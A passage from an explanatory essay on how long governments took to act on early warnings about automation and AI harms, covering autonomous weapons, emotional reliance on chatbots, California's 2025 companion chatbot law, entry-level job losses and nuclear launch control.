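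| Officers with no time to judge (1964) | Reports from Gaza, 2024 | About 60 years | Wrote general rules on human judgement |
| Emotional reliance on programs (1976) | Trials of 2025, with mixed results | About 49 years | Almost nothing |

These delays are approximate, because researchers can only measure a harm after they start looking for it. People were forming attachments to companion chatbots years before anyone ran a large trial.

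A long delay gave governments time, but they mostly didn't use it. The American Interest points out that the debate about automation rose and fell with unemployment rather than with the technology, so it had ended by the time automation began to hurt American industry. Politicians then blamed Japan. Lawmakers waited for visible victims before regulating chatbots. California passed a law on companion chatbots in October 2025, after parents sued AI companies over the suicides of their teenage children. It requires companies to have a procedure for users who talk of suicide, and to remind children regularly that they are talking to a machine.

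If AI caused part of the gap in the payroll data, the harm to entry-level jobs had already begun when Amodei gave his warning in 2025.

Nuclear launch is the only area where governments clearly acted before any known harm. Their promise to keep the launch decision in human hands was easy to make, since no president wanted to give it up. A guaranteed income, by contrast, would have been very expensive, and by 1966 unemployment had fallen below 4 per cent, so few voters saw why they should pay for one.
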